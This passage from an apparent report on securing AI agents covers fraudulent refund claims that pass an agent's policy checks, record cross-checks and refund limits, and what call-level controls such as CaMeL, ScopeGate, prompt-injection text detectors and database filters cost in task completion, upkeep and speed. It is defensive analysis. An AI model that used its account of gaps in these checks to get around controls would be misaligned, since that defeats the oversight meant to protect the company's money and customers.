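The dishonest refund passes almost every check because it breaks no rule about tools, values or sources. To catch it, the company needs another source of facts. Software could look up the parcel in the delivery firm's records before it allows a refund, or require a warehouse entry before it pays an invoice. The attacker would then have to change those records too, or make a claim the records don't cover, such as that the parcel arrived with broken contents.

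Companies faced false claims of this kind before they used agents, and human staff believe some of them. An agent may increase the losses by answering many claims quickly and in the same way. A limit on the number and total value of refunds per customer would contain the losses even if some lies went undetected.

### What strict checks cost

The measured loss of usefulness from these controls ranges from very small to large, though a common objection is that any policy strict enough to protect a company will make the agent useless.

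CaMeL, which makes the agent plan before it reads, lowers task completion more than any other call-level control with published figures. The drop averaged 21.6 percentage points in the industrial tasks that Peters-Gill and colleagues used.

A check on arguments doesn't affect the agent's planning and refuses a call only when a value falls outside the policy. ScopeGate refused none of the ten legitimate calls in its main test. That is encouraging, but a gate that wrongly refused a quarter of legitimate calls would still allow all ten about one time in eighteen. The test also didn't include suppliers with new bank accounts, the honest cases such a policy is most likely to block.

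Defences that look for suspicious text can reduce an agent's usefulness at least as much as strict policies do. In the AgentDojo tests by Ying and colleagues, an undefended agent completed 85% of tasks when nobody attacked it. A text detector cut this to 40%, and spotlighting cut it to 62.5%.

Completion rates don't measure the work of maintaining these checks. Agentic JWT requires a company to register an agent again whenever its prompt, tools or settings change, and ScopeGate requires someone to keep the list of accounts current. Keeping that list may add little work for payouts, because a careful company already verifies new bank details before paying. But a list of permitted recipients would block much of the work of an agent that writes to new customers all day.

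Checks can also slow an agent down. In the hotel company's database, a query for three hotels took a median of 65 milliseconds with a simple filter and 452 milliseconds with the full set of checks. For a user with 15 hotels, it took about ten seconds. Baig and colleagues traced most of the extra time at three hotels to a missing database index. Without the index, the database had to test whether each booking had been deleted. This also explains the jump to ten seconds. They couldn't add the index to the read-only copy they were testing, so they haven't confirmed that it would fix the delay.

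The company was using the weaker of two designs. In that design, the application adds the filter, so any program that bypasses the application can read every hotel's records. In the stronger design, the database itself enforces the limit. At 20 hotels, a query took about 1.5 seconds with the stronger design and 10.1 seconds with the weaker one.
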